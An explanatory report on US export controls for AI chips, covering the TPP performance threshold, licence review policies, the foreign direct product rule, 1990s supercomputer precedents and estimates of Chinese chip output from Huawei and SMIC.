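# US Export Controls on AI Chips Made in the United States, and What They Mean for Compute Governance

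## AI chips, computing power and export licences

Export controls are government rules on which goods may leave a country, who may receive them and for what use. In October 2022 the United States first applied such rules to the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence (AI), and it has revised them several times since. Sending one of these chips to China, to any of several dozen other countries, or to a Chinese company elsewhere requires a licence from the US government. The rules cover chips made in Arizona as well as those made in Taiwan. Nobody needs such a licence to make, sell or use the same chips inside the United States.

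### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models in data centres. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first developed to draw images for video games. Drawing images and running AI models both require many small calculations that a chip can do at the same time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, adapted its GPUs to AI arithmetic. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, units that could each do 64 of these operations in one tick of the chip's clock by multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers and adding a third grid. Demand for compute, the computing power used to train and run models, doubles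 every six to ten months for the largest models, and developers meet it mostly by buying more and faster chips.

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories. Its lead comes from software as well as hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that rival AMD's best 2025 chip was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's on 16-bit arithmetic, yet Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, remain more efficient and more widely used.

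A foundry is a company that fabricates chips to other firms' designs, and the piece of silicon it produces is called a die. The main foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has done most of this work in Taiwan and now also fabricates AI chips in Arizona. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and is made with TSMC's 4N process, according to the Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a page for users of a German university's computing cluster. A chip is US-made if its die is fabricated in the United States, even if the later steps happen abroad.

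AI chips need a large, fast store of data beside the processor die. They use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. SK Hynix of South Korea has been the leading supplier. Packaging then joins the die and the memory stacks into one unit. TSMC also leads in packaging, which it does mostly in Taiwan, so a die made in Arizona may cross the Pacific before it becomes a finished product. Contract manufacturers, of which Taiwan's Foxconn is the largest, mount the packaged chips in servers, commonly eight to a machine. Cloud companies, of which Amazon is the largest, install the servers in data centres and rent them out by the hour, so a customer in one country can use a chip located in another.

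### The control list and the licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), get their legal authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act provides for a list of controlled items and for licences covering three kinds of movement. An export sends an item out of the United States. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) changes its user or its use within a single foreign country. An item is "subject to the EAR" if the rules cover it, whether or not a given shipment needs a licence. They cover many chips fabricated abroad through the foreign direct product rule.

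The Commerce Control List gives each type of controlled item a number, which is 3A090 for AI chips. Paragraph a of that entry covers the most powerful chips, paragraph b a weaker tier, and paragraph c high-bandwidth memory that is not already in a package with a processor. According to a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain chips above the limits in 3A090, so installing such a chip in a server does not avoid the controls. The rules are looser for gaming hardware, because 3A090 excludes any processor that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, unless its computing power reaches the top threshold. Above that threshold, a licence exception may let the exporter ship without an individual licence if it meets set conditions.

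BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the first Trump administration relied mostly on this list, above all against the Chinese technology company Huawei. One weakness of listing companies by name is that they can restructure. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not add Honor to the list, and Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers. The 2022 chip entries instead apply based on the product and destination, whoever the buyer is.

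A licence requirement determines whether an exporter must apply for a licence, while a licence review policy determines how officials treat the application. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the controls to more countries, it adopted a presumption of approval for most of the listed destinations. It set a presumption of denial for Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. Under a presumption of denial, the bureau refuses the application unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. A third policy, case-by-case review, has no presumption either way.

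The review policy for export licences can change while the licence requirement stays the same. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for shipping Nvidia's H200 to China but moved applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on US supply and testing. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. If that is right, a presumption of denial deters some companies from applying, and counts of refused licences will understate its effect.

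As of November 2026, exporters need a licence for exports to about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), although in five of them qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to supply a buyer anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. They therefore need one to supply the German subsidiary of a Chinese company.

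### Total processing performance

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a measure that it calls total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the speed on a data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so the formula also multiplies by bit length to make scores for different formats comparable. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations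 a second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800, which is the main threshold in paragraph a of the chip entry. If a chip contains several processing units, their scores are added together.

Nvidia lists the standard server version of the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros when at least half the values in the data are zero. BIS counts only the dense speed, without the shortcut, which is half as high, at 1,979 trillion. Multiplying this by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832, about 3.3 times the threshold. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP, since the dense speed is 989.5 trillion operations a second and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

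The formula takes the highest score that a chip achieves at any bit length. Nvidia lists the H100 at 67 trillion operations a second on the 64-bit numbers that scientists use for physical simulation. On that format alone, the chip would score 4,288 and fall below the threshold.

TPP does not measure memory. Nvidia lists the H200 with the same arithmetic speeds as the H100, so both have a TPP of 15,832. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and can read it at 4.8 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35. Nvidia says this makes the H200 up to twice as fast at running some language models. BIS took some account of memory in January 2026. To qualify for the easier review, a chip bound for China must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second, and the H200 meets both limits.

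A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under paragraph a if its performance density is 5.92 or more. This test is meant to cover small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers to match a few big ones.

In 2022, the entry applied only to chips that passed two tests: a TPP of at least 4,800 or its equivalent, and a link to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that kept nearly all the computing power but slowed the link to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link test and added a performance density test, changes that brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia's next chip for China, the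 H20, had fewer processing cores but kept its fast memory, which is useful for running models even when computing power is modest.

The threshold has stayed at 4,800 TPP while chips have become more powerful. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the most powerful Nvidia chip on the US market in 2025, the B300, with the best chip Nvidia could ship to restricted countries. When that was the H20, the B300 had 23.6 times its TPP. After the US government agreed to sales of the H200, the ratio fell to 3.54. Multiplying the H200's TPP by that ratio gives roughly 56,000 for the B300, nearly twelve times the threshold. These ratios compare the processing performance of single chips and ignore memory. They also assume that the controls hold and that no foreign rival offers a comparable chip.

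### The rules in order

- October 2022: BIS imposes the first controls on advanced AI chips and on computers that contain them, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).
- October 2023: BIS simplifies the thresholds, adds performance density and extends the controls to more countries.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that also covers the weights (the learned parameters) of some AI models; the government never enforces it.
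- January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for sales of chips in the H200's class to China and Macau.
- November 2026: BIS restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of compute to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, adds five countries to the licence list and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

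Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes export controls as widening steadily over the long term, though "in fits and starts". The January 2026 rule does not fit that description well, because it loosened the terms for the H200, the chip Chinese buyers could most readily use in place of the H20. Both 2026 rules are in force, so an American exporter may now have a better chance of getting a licence to sell H200s to a company in Shanghai than it had a year earlier. The same exporter may also need a licence that was not previously required to supply a data centre in a third country that serves that company.

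### Compute governance

Compute governance means steering the development of AI by tracking, allocating or restricting access to compute. Its supporters point out that training data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see, whereas the largest AI models depend on physical chips, which a few companies produce and authorities can in principle count. A government could therefore require the owners of large data centres to report what they have, reserve computing time for public research, or deny chips to users it considers dangerous. Export licensing is an example of the last approach. It is the most developed case of a state restricting access to AI compute, with a numerical threshold, a licensing office and penalties, so writers on compute governance have paid it close attention. BIS, however, designed the system to regulate the movement of chips across borders and who receives them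 abroad.

US export rules treat a chip differently depending on its destination, even though its performance is the same everywhere. Suppose TSMC fabricates a die in Arizona for a chip as powerful as the H200. Once the chip is finished and back in the United States, its owner can sell it to a data centre in Texas without applying to BIS, and the export rules do not limit the size of the model that an American buyer trains with it. The owner needs a licence to send the same chip to Shanghai, and BIS may refuse it.

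## Why the United States restricts exports of chips made on its own soil

The US government licenses chips by destination because it locates the danger in foreign use. The argument has four steps:

1. The harm that the government fears comes from what a foreign user does with the chip.
2. The seller does not bear that harm, so the price of the chip does not reflect it.
3. US officials have little power over a chip once it is abroad, so the border is the last point at which they can easily act.
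4. A control should therefore depend on what the chip can do and where it is going. The place of manufacture changes neither.

US officials worried about foreign military use of computers before AI chips existed. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, collected official assessments of how powerful computers could help a rival's military. The Energy Department had concluded in 2001 that more computing power lets a nuclear weapons programme run its studies faster and so reach full-scale testing sooner. Another assessment from that year warned that computers can replace live tests and large manufacturing operations, which reveal a weapons programme to outside observers.

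The controls on AI chips have wider aims. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials want to slow China's development of competitive capabilities in defence, intelligence and other fields, and to keep the American lead in chips and AI. They also cite military-civil fusion, China's policy of putting commercial technology to military use. If an army can use private companies' computers, a licensing officer learns little from the fact that a buyer sells advertising, which is a reason to base the rule on the buyer's country. But limiting a whole country's compute is a different task from keeping a few thousand chips from a weapons laboratory, because it depends on the total number of chips that get through.

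The claim about the seller is the ordinary economic argument about external costs. A chip company weighs the price of a chip against the cost of making it, but not the harm to other people if the chip later helps to design a missile. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in December 2025 that he supported export control and also wanted to offer "the most competitive chips we can to the Chinese market", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). A year later the Senate Banking Committee questioned him about Nvidia chips that had reached China. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records Senator Elizabeth Warren's charge that he had raised profits "by putting America's national security at risk". The economic argument does not depend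 on her being right about his motives. Sellers do face fines and lose political trust when their chips are diverted, but mostly because the controls exist.

US officials have had difficulty checking on powerful computers after export. Licences typically limited where the machine could be kept and how the buyer could use it, and officials were supposed to visit and check. GAO found that they had been unable to make many of these visits in China. A Commerce Department official testified in January 2002 that the Chinese government dictated the schedule, and more than 700 checks were outstanding. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has also had trouble inspecting licensed users in China more recently.

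Export controls are easiest to enforce on chips made in the United States, because the plant and the port of departure are both on American territory and officials can stop the shipment themselves. A chip that TSMC fabricates in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia never enters the United States, so controlling it requires rules that apply abroad and some help from other governments.

If Congress exempted US-made chips, perhaps to reward companies that manufacture at home, a Shanghai company that could not get an Nvidia chip from a Taiwanese plant could order the same design from Arizona. Nvidia would have good reason to fill its Chinese orders there. American factories would then supply the buyers the controls are meant to block, and the remaining rules on Taiwanese-made chips would do little except move production. Washington also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls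 on chipmaking equipment, and neither government would have much reason to keep restricting its own firms while American plants filled Chinese orders.

### Scarce materials and supercomputers

The United States controlled exports of domestic goods long before it controlled foreign-made ones. The *Export Control Act of 1949* gave the President power to "prohibit or curtail the exportation from the United States" of any articles, materials or supplies, including technical data. That power did not cover goods that a foreign factory sold to a foreign buyer.

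Congress listed three aims in the Export Control Act of 1949. The first was to protect the domestic economy from "the excessive drain of scarce materials" and from the inflation that foreign demand could cause. The others were to further foreign policy and to monitor exports that mattered to national security. The Act replaced a power that Congress had granted in 1940, and it was due to lapse in June 1951. According to a National Academies history, people still regarded such controls as "temporary", although licensing for the Soviet bloc had already begun. Congress kept the scarcity aim in the Export Administration Act of 1979. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*, that law expired repeatedly, most recently in August 2001, and presidents used an emergency powers statute to keep the licensing system running.

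The nearest precedent for the AI chip threshold is the control on high-performance computers in the 1990s. The Commerce Department rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a single measure of arithmetic speed much like TPP, and required a licence above a set level. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had about 50 members, including China, Russia, India and Israel. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), civilian buyers in Tier 3 could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while sales to military buyers required a licence from 2,000 MTOPS. In August 2000 the government replaced these two levels with a single limit of 28,000. It later raised the limit to 85,000, and then to 190,000 in January 2002. GAO counted seven revisions from 1993 to January 2002 and a nearly thousandfold total increase, which implies a starting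 level near 200.

Presidents justified the changes by the speed of technical progress, but GAO's auditors were not persuaded that this was enough. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 loosening rested on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its main conclusion, that such computers were too widely available to control. In the 2002 case, the President's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which approached 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the report and found that only Unisys was making such a machine. The prediction had come from industry, and Commerce had not checked it with a foreign availability assessment. Few sales were at stake, as Commerce received 16 applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15.

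Buyers could get around the limits by linking uncontrolled machines into a cluster. By early 2000, clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the government set that August. In an analysis that GAO quoted, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. The State Department thought clustering had made control impossible, but the Defense Department concluded in a 2001 analysis that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine. Specialists at the Los Alamos laboratory observed that clusters are harder to run than to build. The performance density test in today's chip rules responds to much the same problem.

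BIS has not raised the AI chip limit in this way, and officials still review each application even under its looser terms for the H200. A fixed limit quickly becomes stricter relative to the best chip on sale. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips doubles every 1.43 years. Keeping the limit fixed avoids the drift of the 1990s, but it also restricts chips that are no longer remarkable.

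The computer limits also show that controls do not always put American firms at a disadvantage. In January 2002 the United States raised its limit alone, while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which 33 countries coordinate such controls, stayed at 28,000 MTOPS. For a while, American exporters could sell some computers without a licence while their rivals still needed one. The forum later raised its own limit to 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

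### The policy aims of the 2018 Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense), replaced the lapsed statute. Its statement of policy leaves out the old aim of conserving scarce goods. Concern for domestic supply returned in 2026, however, in the conditions on H200 sales to China. The Act allows controls on items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of US security, and controls that significantly further foreign policy. Officials may use these controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy of the United States".

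In the same section, Congress also tied national security to American leadership in science and manufacturing, stated that such leadership requires US companies to be "competitive in global markets", and called for continuing evaluation of how the controls affect that leadership. In another paragraph, it acknowledged that controls by one country alone are generally less effective when an item is "widely available from foreign sources". The strongest objection to the chip controls therefore has some basis in the statute that authorises them. None of the paragraphs sets a different standard for goods based on where a company made them.

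### When the buyer has another supplier

Refusing a sale prevents harm only if it leaves the buyer worse off. If a Chinese company can get an equal chip from Huawei, the refusal changes nothing for the Chinese army. Nvidia loses the sale and the research money it would have brought in, and Huawei gains both. Programmers who learn Huawei's tools may not return to Nvidia's. This is the foreign availability argument. The export regulations contain a test for it, which GAO summarised as whether items of comparable quality are available from non-US sources in quantities that would make the control ineffective.

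In December 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told President Trump and Republican senators that restrictions on Nvidia's sales would only benefit Chinese firms such as Huawei, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Nvidia and AMD also argued that tighter controls could speed up China's efforts to build a fully domestic chip industry. Events in 2026 gave these arguments some support. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported Huang's statement that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI accelerators had fallen to zero, while Huawei expected its own AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had tuned its V4 model for Huawei's chips and given Huawei early access that it did not offer Nvidia or AMD. The journalist Maggie Eastland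 reported in December 2026 that Nvidia had still earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months to October, though it was telling investors to expect nothing further.

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted to replace American chips anyway. In 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, China adopted a plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. The controls may have sped up the plan, but nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without them.

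Beijing has also discouraged purchases that Washington was willing to allow. World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that senior Chinese officials were insulted when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. Regulators then privately told companies to stop buying. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang had warned large users that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor. If this is accurate, Nvidia would have lost some of its Chinese business even without a US licence rule, and repealing the rule would not win all of it back.

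The cost of a refused sale also depends on whether Nvidia has another customer for the chip. High-bandwidth memory is so scarce that Nvidia is considering putting less of it in its next flagship chip, according to the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia can probably sell a chip barred from China to another buyer, so it loses much less than the sale price. This holds only while the shortage lasts, and selling the chip elsewhere does not help Nvidia keep its position among Chinese programmers.

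Huang has since changed his tone. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes him as telling senators that export compliance is "essential to protecting national security" and that he had been slow to see his company's place in geopolitics. He made both remarks in his opening statement to a committee examining how Nvidia's chips had reached China, so they are poor evidence for or against the controls.

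### What Huawei and SMIC can supply

Most published figures for China's chip production are estimates, which makes it hard to settle whether China has chips of comparable quality and in sufficient quantity. One of the few counts comes from Huawei. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports the company's announcement that customers have installed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", large linked systems of its Ascend 910C chips. If each has 384 chips, like the system Huawei introduced in 2025, that makes at least 384,000 chips. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, discloses in its annual report how many units it made and sold, and Epoch AI bases its Cambricon figures on those disclosures. For Huawei, Epoch AI has to combine outside analysts' estimates.

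On quality, the foreign availability argument was strongest for the H20, is weaker for the H200, and fails for the B300. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. That gives it a TPP of about 8,000, well above the 4,800 threshold, so China can already make a chip with more arithmetic power than the H20, whose TPP is roughly 2,400. The Ascend 950 has only about half the H200's TPP of 15,832. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers, though World Journal puts the gap between the two companies' best chips at about fourfold.

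One version of the Ascend 950 comes closer to the H200 in memory speed, at 4 terabytes a second against 4.8, but the version that Huawei mass-produced first reaches only 1.6. Software is a further disadvantage for Huawei. It sent engineers to help DeepSeek train an earlier model on Ascend chips, and they could not complete a training run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training, when they could get them, for at least the next few years. DeepSeek's V4 does not contradict this, because the work with Huawei that Tom's Hardware describes was on running the finished model.

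Some of Huawei's chips contain foreign-made parts. The older 910C has a higher TPP than the 950, about 12,000 by the conversion in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, but analysts who took one apart found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI says that Huawei evaded the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, and that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million memory stacks before US restrictions on them took effect. The 910C was available partly because the controls were evaded or came late, which is as good a reason to tighten them as to drop them.

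SMIC, China's leading foundry, now makes the dies for Huawei's Ascend 950. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. US equipment controls keep SMIC from closing that gap with better machines. Estimates of its capacity differ. World Journal gives Chinese chipmakers about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, whereas SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC alone at 45,000 by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and called this conservative. SemiAnalysis calculated that this capacity would yield tens of millions of dies a year if all of it went to Huawei's AI chips.

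Finished chips are far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026, a figure the Wall Street Journal's sources also gave, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same arithmetic speed, Epoch AI's estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would therefore be under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of the error range most favourable to Huawei. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall mainly to memory. It estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and it expects the stockpile to run out during the year. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, instead blames a shortage of advanced chip fabrication. World Journal reports that Huawei's planned output of 750,000 Ascend 950s falls well below demand.

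The comparison with Nvidia's worldwide output can mislead, however, because Nvidia never sold all its chips to China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers have legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign suppliers since 2020. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 alone is nearly twice that. ChinaTalk puts the total from all Chinese designers so far at 904,000, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million, but doubts whether the chips deliver their promised speed. Even at the bottom of that range, a Chinese weapons laboratory or intelligence service could find a few thousand domestic chips. American controls cannot plausibly deny compute to such a user, but they can still limit China's total compute, and the shortage of Chinese chips helps them do so.

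It is uncertain how long China's chip production bottleneck will matter. Epoch AI estimated that, even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory plants, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Liang thinks the bottleneck will ease markedly after about five years. If he is right, the case for refusing to export H200-class chips to China will be much weaker in the early 2030s than it was in 2026.

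## How the rules reach a chip, wherever it was made

As a rule, an item needs a licence from BIS only if it is subject to the EAR, and many items subject to the EAR do not need one. A pencil in Phoenix is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, but anyone may buy it without a licence. An AI chip above the control threshold is subject to the EAR almost anywhere in the world, but it needs a licence only for some destinations, buyers and uses.

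### Four routes into the regulations

Section 734.3 of the regulations, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sets out four routes by which an item comes under them:

1. Location: the item is in the United States.
2. Origin: the item is of US origin, wherever it is now.
3. Content: a foreign maker built the item, but controlled US parts or software account for more than a set share of its value.
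4. Direct product: a foreign maker produced the item with certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology.

BIS's own list has five entries because it separates products of US technology from products of plants that depend on that technology. The routes overlap, and any one of them is enough to bring a chip under the rules.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover everything located in the United States, whoever made or owns it. That includes goods that are only passing through and goods in a foreign trade zone, which customs officers treat as outside the country when they charge import duty. If a Taiwanese server on its way to Brazil changes planes in Alaska, it is subject to the EAR while it is on the ground there, and its next flight is an export from the United States.

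An American-made item remains subject to the EAR after it leaves the United States. If a German company buys an American-made chip and sells it years later to a firm in Vietnam, the EAR still applies to the second sale. BIS sets no time limit or minimum value for this rule.

A foreign-made product comes under the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The limit is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few heavily sanctioned ones, such as Iran and North Korea. Lawyers call an amount at or below the limit *de minimis*, meaning too small to matter. "Controlled" parts are roughly those that would themselves need a licence for the destination country. Suppose a Malaysian firm builds a laboratory instrument worth $100,000 with $20,000 of controlled American parts. At 20%, a sale to Iran comes under the EAR, but a sale to Vietnam does not unless another route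 applies. For some goods BIS has set the limit at zero. In November 2026 it also withdrew the *de minimis* allowance for AI chips inside foreign-made equipment when the seller knows that the equipment will serve a data centre of the kind the new rule restricts, according to Morrison Foerster.

BIS does not regulate most arms, which the State Department controls under its own rules, or reactor parts, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls. Published information, the results of fundamental research and the contents of patents are also outside the EAR. The exclusions for information protect a physicist who publishes a paper on chip design, but not a company that sells chips.

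The location, origin and content routes all depend on something physically American, and an H100 has very little of that. Nvidia designs it in California, but TSMC fabricates it in Taiwan and packages it there with memory from South Korea. The American contribution is know-how, namely the design, the software engineers use to lay out circuits, and the technology behind many of the machines in the plant. The direct product route exists for cases such as a Taiwanese firm building these chips into a server with hardly any US content and shipping it straight to Shanghai.

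### The direct product rule for AI chips

The regulations contain about ten foreign direct product rules, each for a different kind of item, buyer or destination. The one for AI chips, the advanced computing rule in section 734.9(h), works in three steps.

1. Classify the item. The rule covers chips in entry 3A090, computers and assemblies in entry 4A090, and a few neighbouring entries for hardware that meets the same thresholds but appears elsewhere on the control list, for instance because it also performs encryption. It covers the technology for making these items too.
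2. Trace how somebody made it. The item qualifies if it is the direct product of technology or software in any of 27 listed categories. It also qualifies if it came from a plant outside the United States, and either the whole plant or a "major component" of it is itself the direct product of such US technology.
3. Look at where it is going. The item qualifies if the seller knows that its destination is "any location worldwide".

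If the item passes all three, it is subject to the EAR. Other parts of the regulations determine whether it needs a licence.

The plant test in the second step has the longest reach. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a major component as equipment that is "essential" to producing the item, including testing equipment. It sets no minimum share, unlike the content route's 25%. One essential machine can be enough, even if it was made outside the US, as long as it is the direct product of the listed US technology. For example, a South Korean company might design an AI chip in Seoul and have another South Korean company fabricate it, with no American firm involved in the sale. The chip is still subject to the EAR if the plant relies on a single etching or inspection machine derived from listed US technology.

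A foundry could escape the rule by replacing every such machine and avoiding the listed American software, but few could do this today and still make competitive chips. BIS can therefore control foreign chips only as long as foreign plants need American tools, and the rule gives some of those plants a reason to look for alternatives. The location and origin routes don't depend on foreign plants' tools, so a chip made in Arizona would remain subject to the EAR even if every plant in Asia stopped buying American machines.

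Almost every chip now passes the third step, because a chip bound for any country can qualify. Earlier versions were narrower. Under the BIS text in force on 1 November 2024, a foreign-made AI chip qualified only if it was going to one of the countries BIS groups together for national security, missile or arms-embargo reasons, with close partners excepted, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. A Taiwan-made chip on its way to a Japanese cloud company in Osaka was therefore not subject to the EAR. It is now, though it usually needs no licence.

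That combination results from the November 2026 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement but kept the worldwide reach of the direct product rule, which Morrison Foerster considers a major development in its own right. BIS can now attach conditions to what the Osaka data centre does with its Taiwan-made chips, because they are already subject to the EAR when they arrive. Under the 2024 text, BIS would have had no authority over them until somebody tried to send them to a listed country or buyer.

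BIS has less control abroad than its legal jurisdiction suggests. It can investigate and inspect outside the United States, but its regulations require its officers to follow the host country's law as far as possible. Companies must comply with local law as well as the EAR, so an exporter in Taiwan may need permission from two governments. Foreign companies mostly comply with the US rules because they have a great deal to lose. TSMC, for example, buys American machines and its largest customers are American. BIS could put its access to those machines and its business with those customers at risk by restricting what suppliers may sell to TSMC.

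### From American goods to foreign factories

The 1949 Act gave the President power only over exports from the United States. By the start of this century, the regulations covered all items in the country, all US-origin items abroad, and US parts built into foreign manufacturers' products (Code of Federal Regulations, *Items subject to the EAR*, 2001). The BIS (2019) list also included certain foreign-made goods that were the direct product of US technology.

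The general direct product rule of that period was narrow, and a version of it is still in force. It applies only when the US technology is sensitive enough that the recipient must give a written assurance about its use, when the resulting product is under national security controls, and when the destination belongs to a few listed country groups. A shipment of ordinary commercial chips to an ordinary commercial buyer rarely meets all three conditions.

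In 2020 BIS changed its method for Huawei, writing a direct product rule that depended on the customer. A foreign-made item came under the EAR if Huawei, or an affiliate that BIS had marked on the Entity List, was buying it or was otherwise a party to the deal. The list of relevant US technology was also much broader, and covered tools that nearly every advanced foundry used. *Understanding the foreign direct product rule*, a guide by the training firm Learn Export Compliance, calls the Huawei rule the "playbook" for what followed. In 2022 BIS applied the same approach to Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. On 24 February 2022, within a day of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it announced two more rules for Russia and Belarus.

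Earlier that month BIS had gathered these rules from two different parts of the regulations into section 734.9. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2022), the move clarified that the rules determine whether a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR. BIS put the licence requirements for the listed companies elsewhere.

The advanced computing rule introduced the first controls on AI chips in October 2022. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a law firm's summary, BIS aimed the 2022 package mainly at China and Macau. The package also restricted US persons' dealings related to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers anywhere in the world, even when those dealings involved no product subject to the EAR. Over the following year, BIS saw Chinese entities using third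 countries to obtain restricted items, so in October 2023 it extended some of the restrictions to Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and other countries.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the direct product rule well beyond finished chips, adding two new versions for chipmaking equipment bound for China and other D:5 destinations. Under these versions, a foreign machine can come under the EAR just because it contains a chip from a plant that depends on US technology. Most modern machines contain a chip and most chip plants use American equipment, so the condition is easy to meet, although BIS excluded some exports from the resulting licence requirement.

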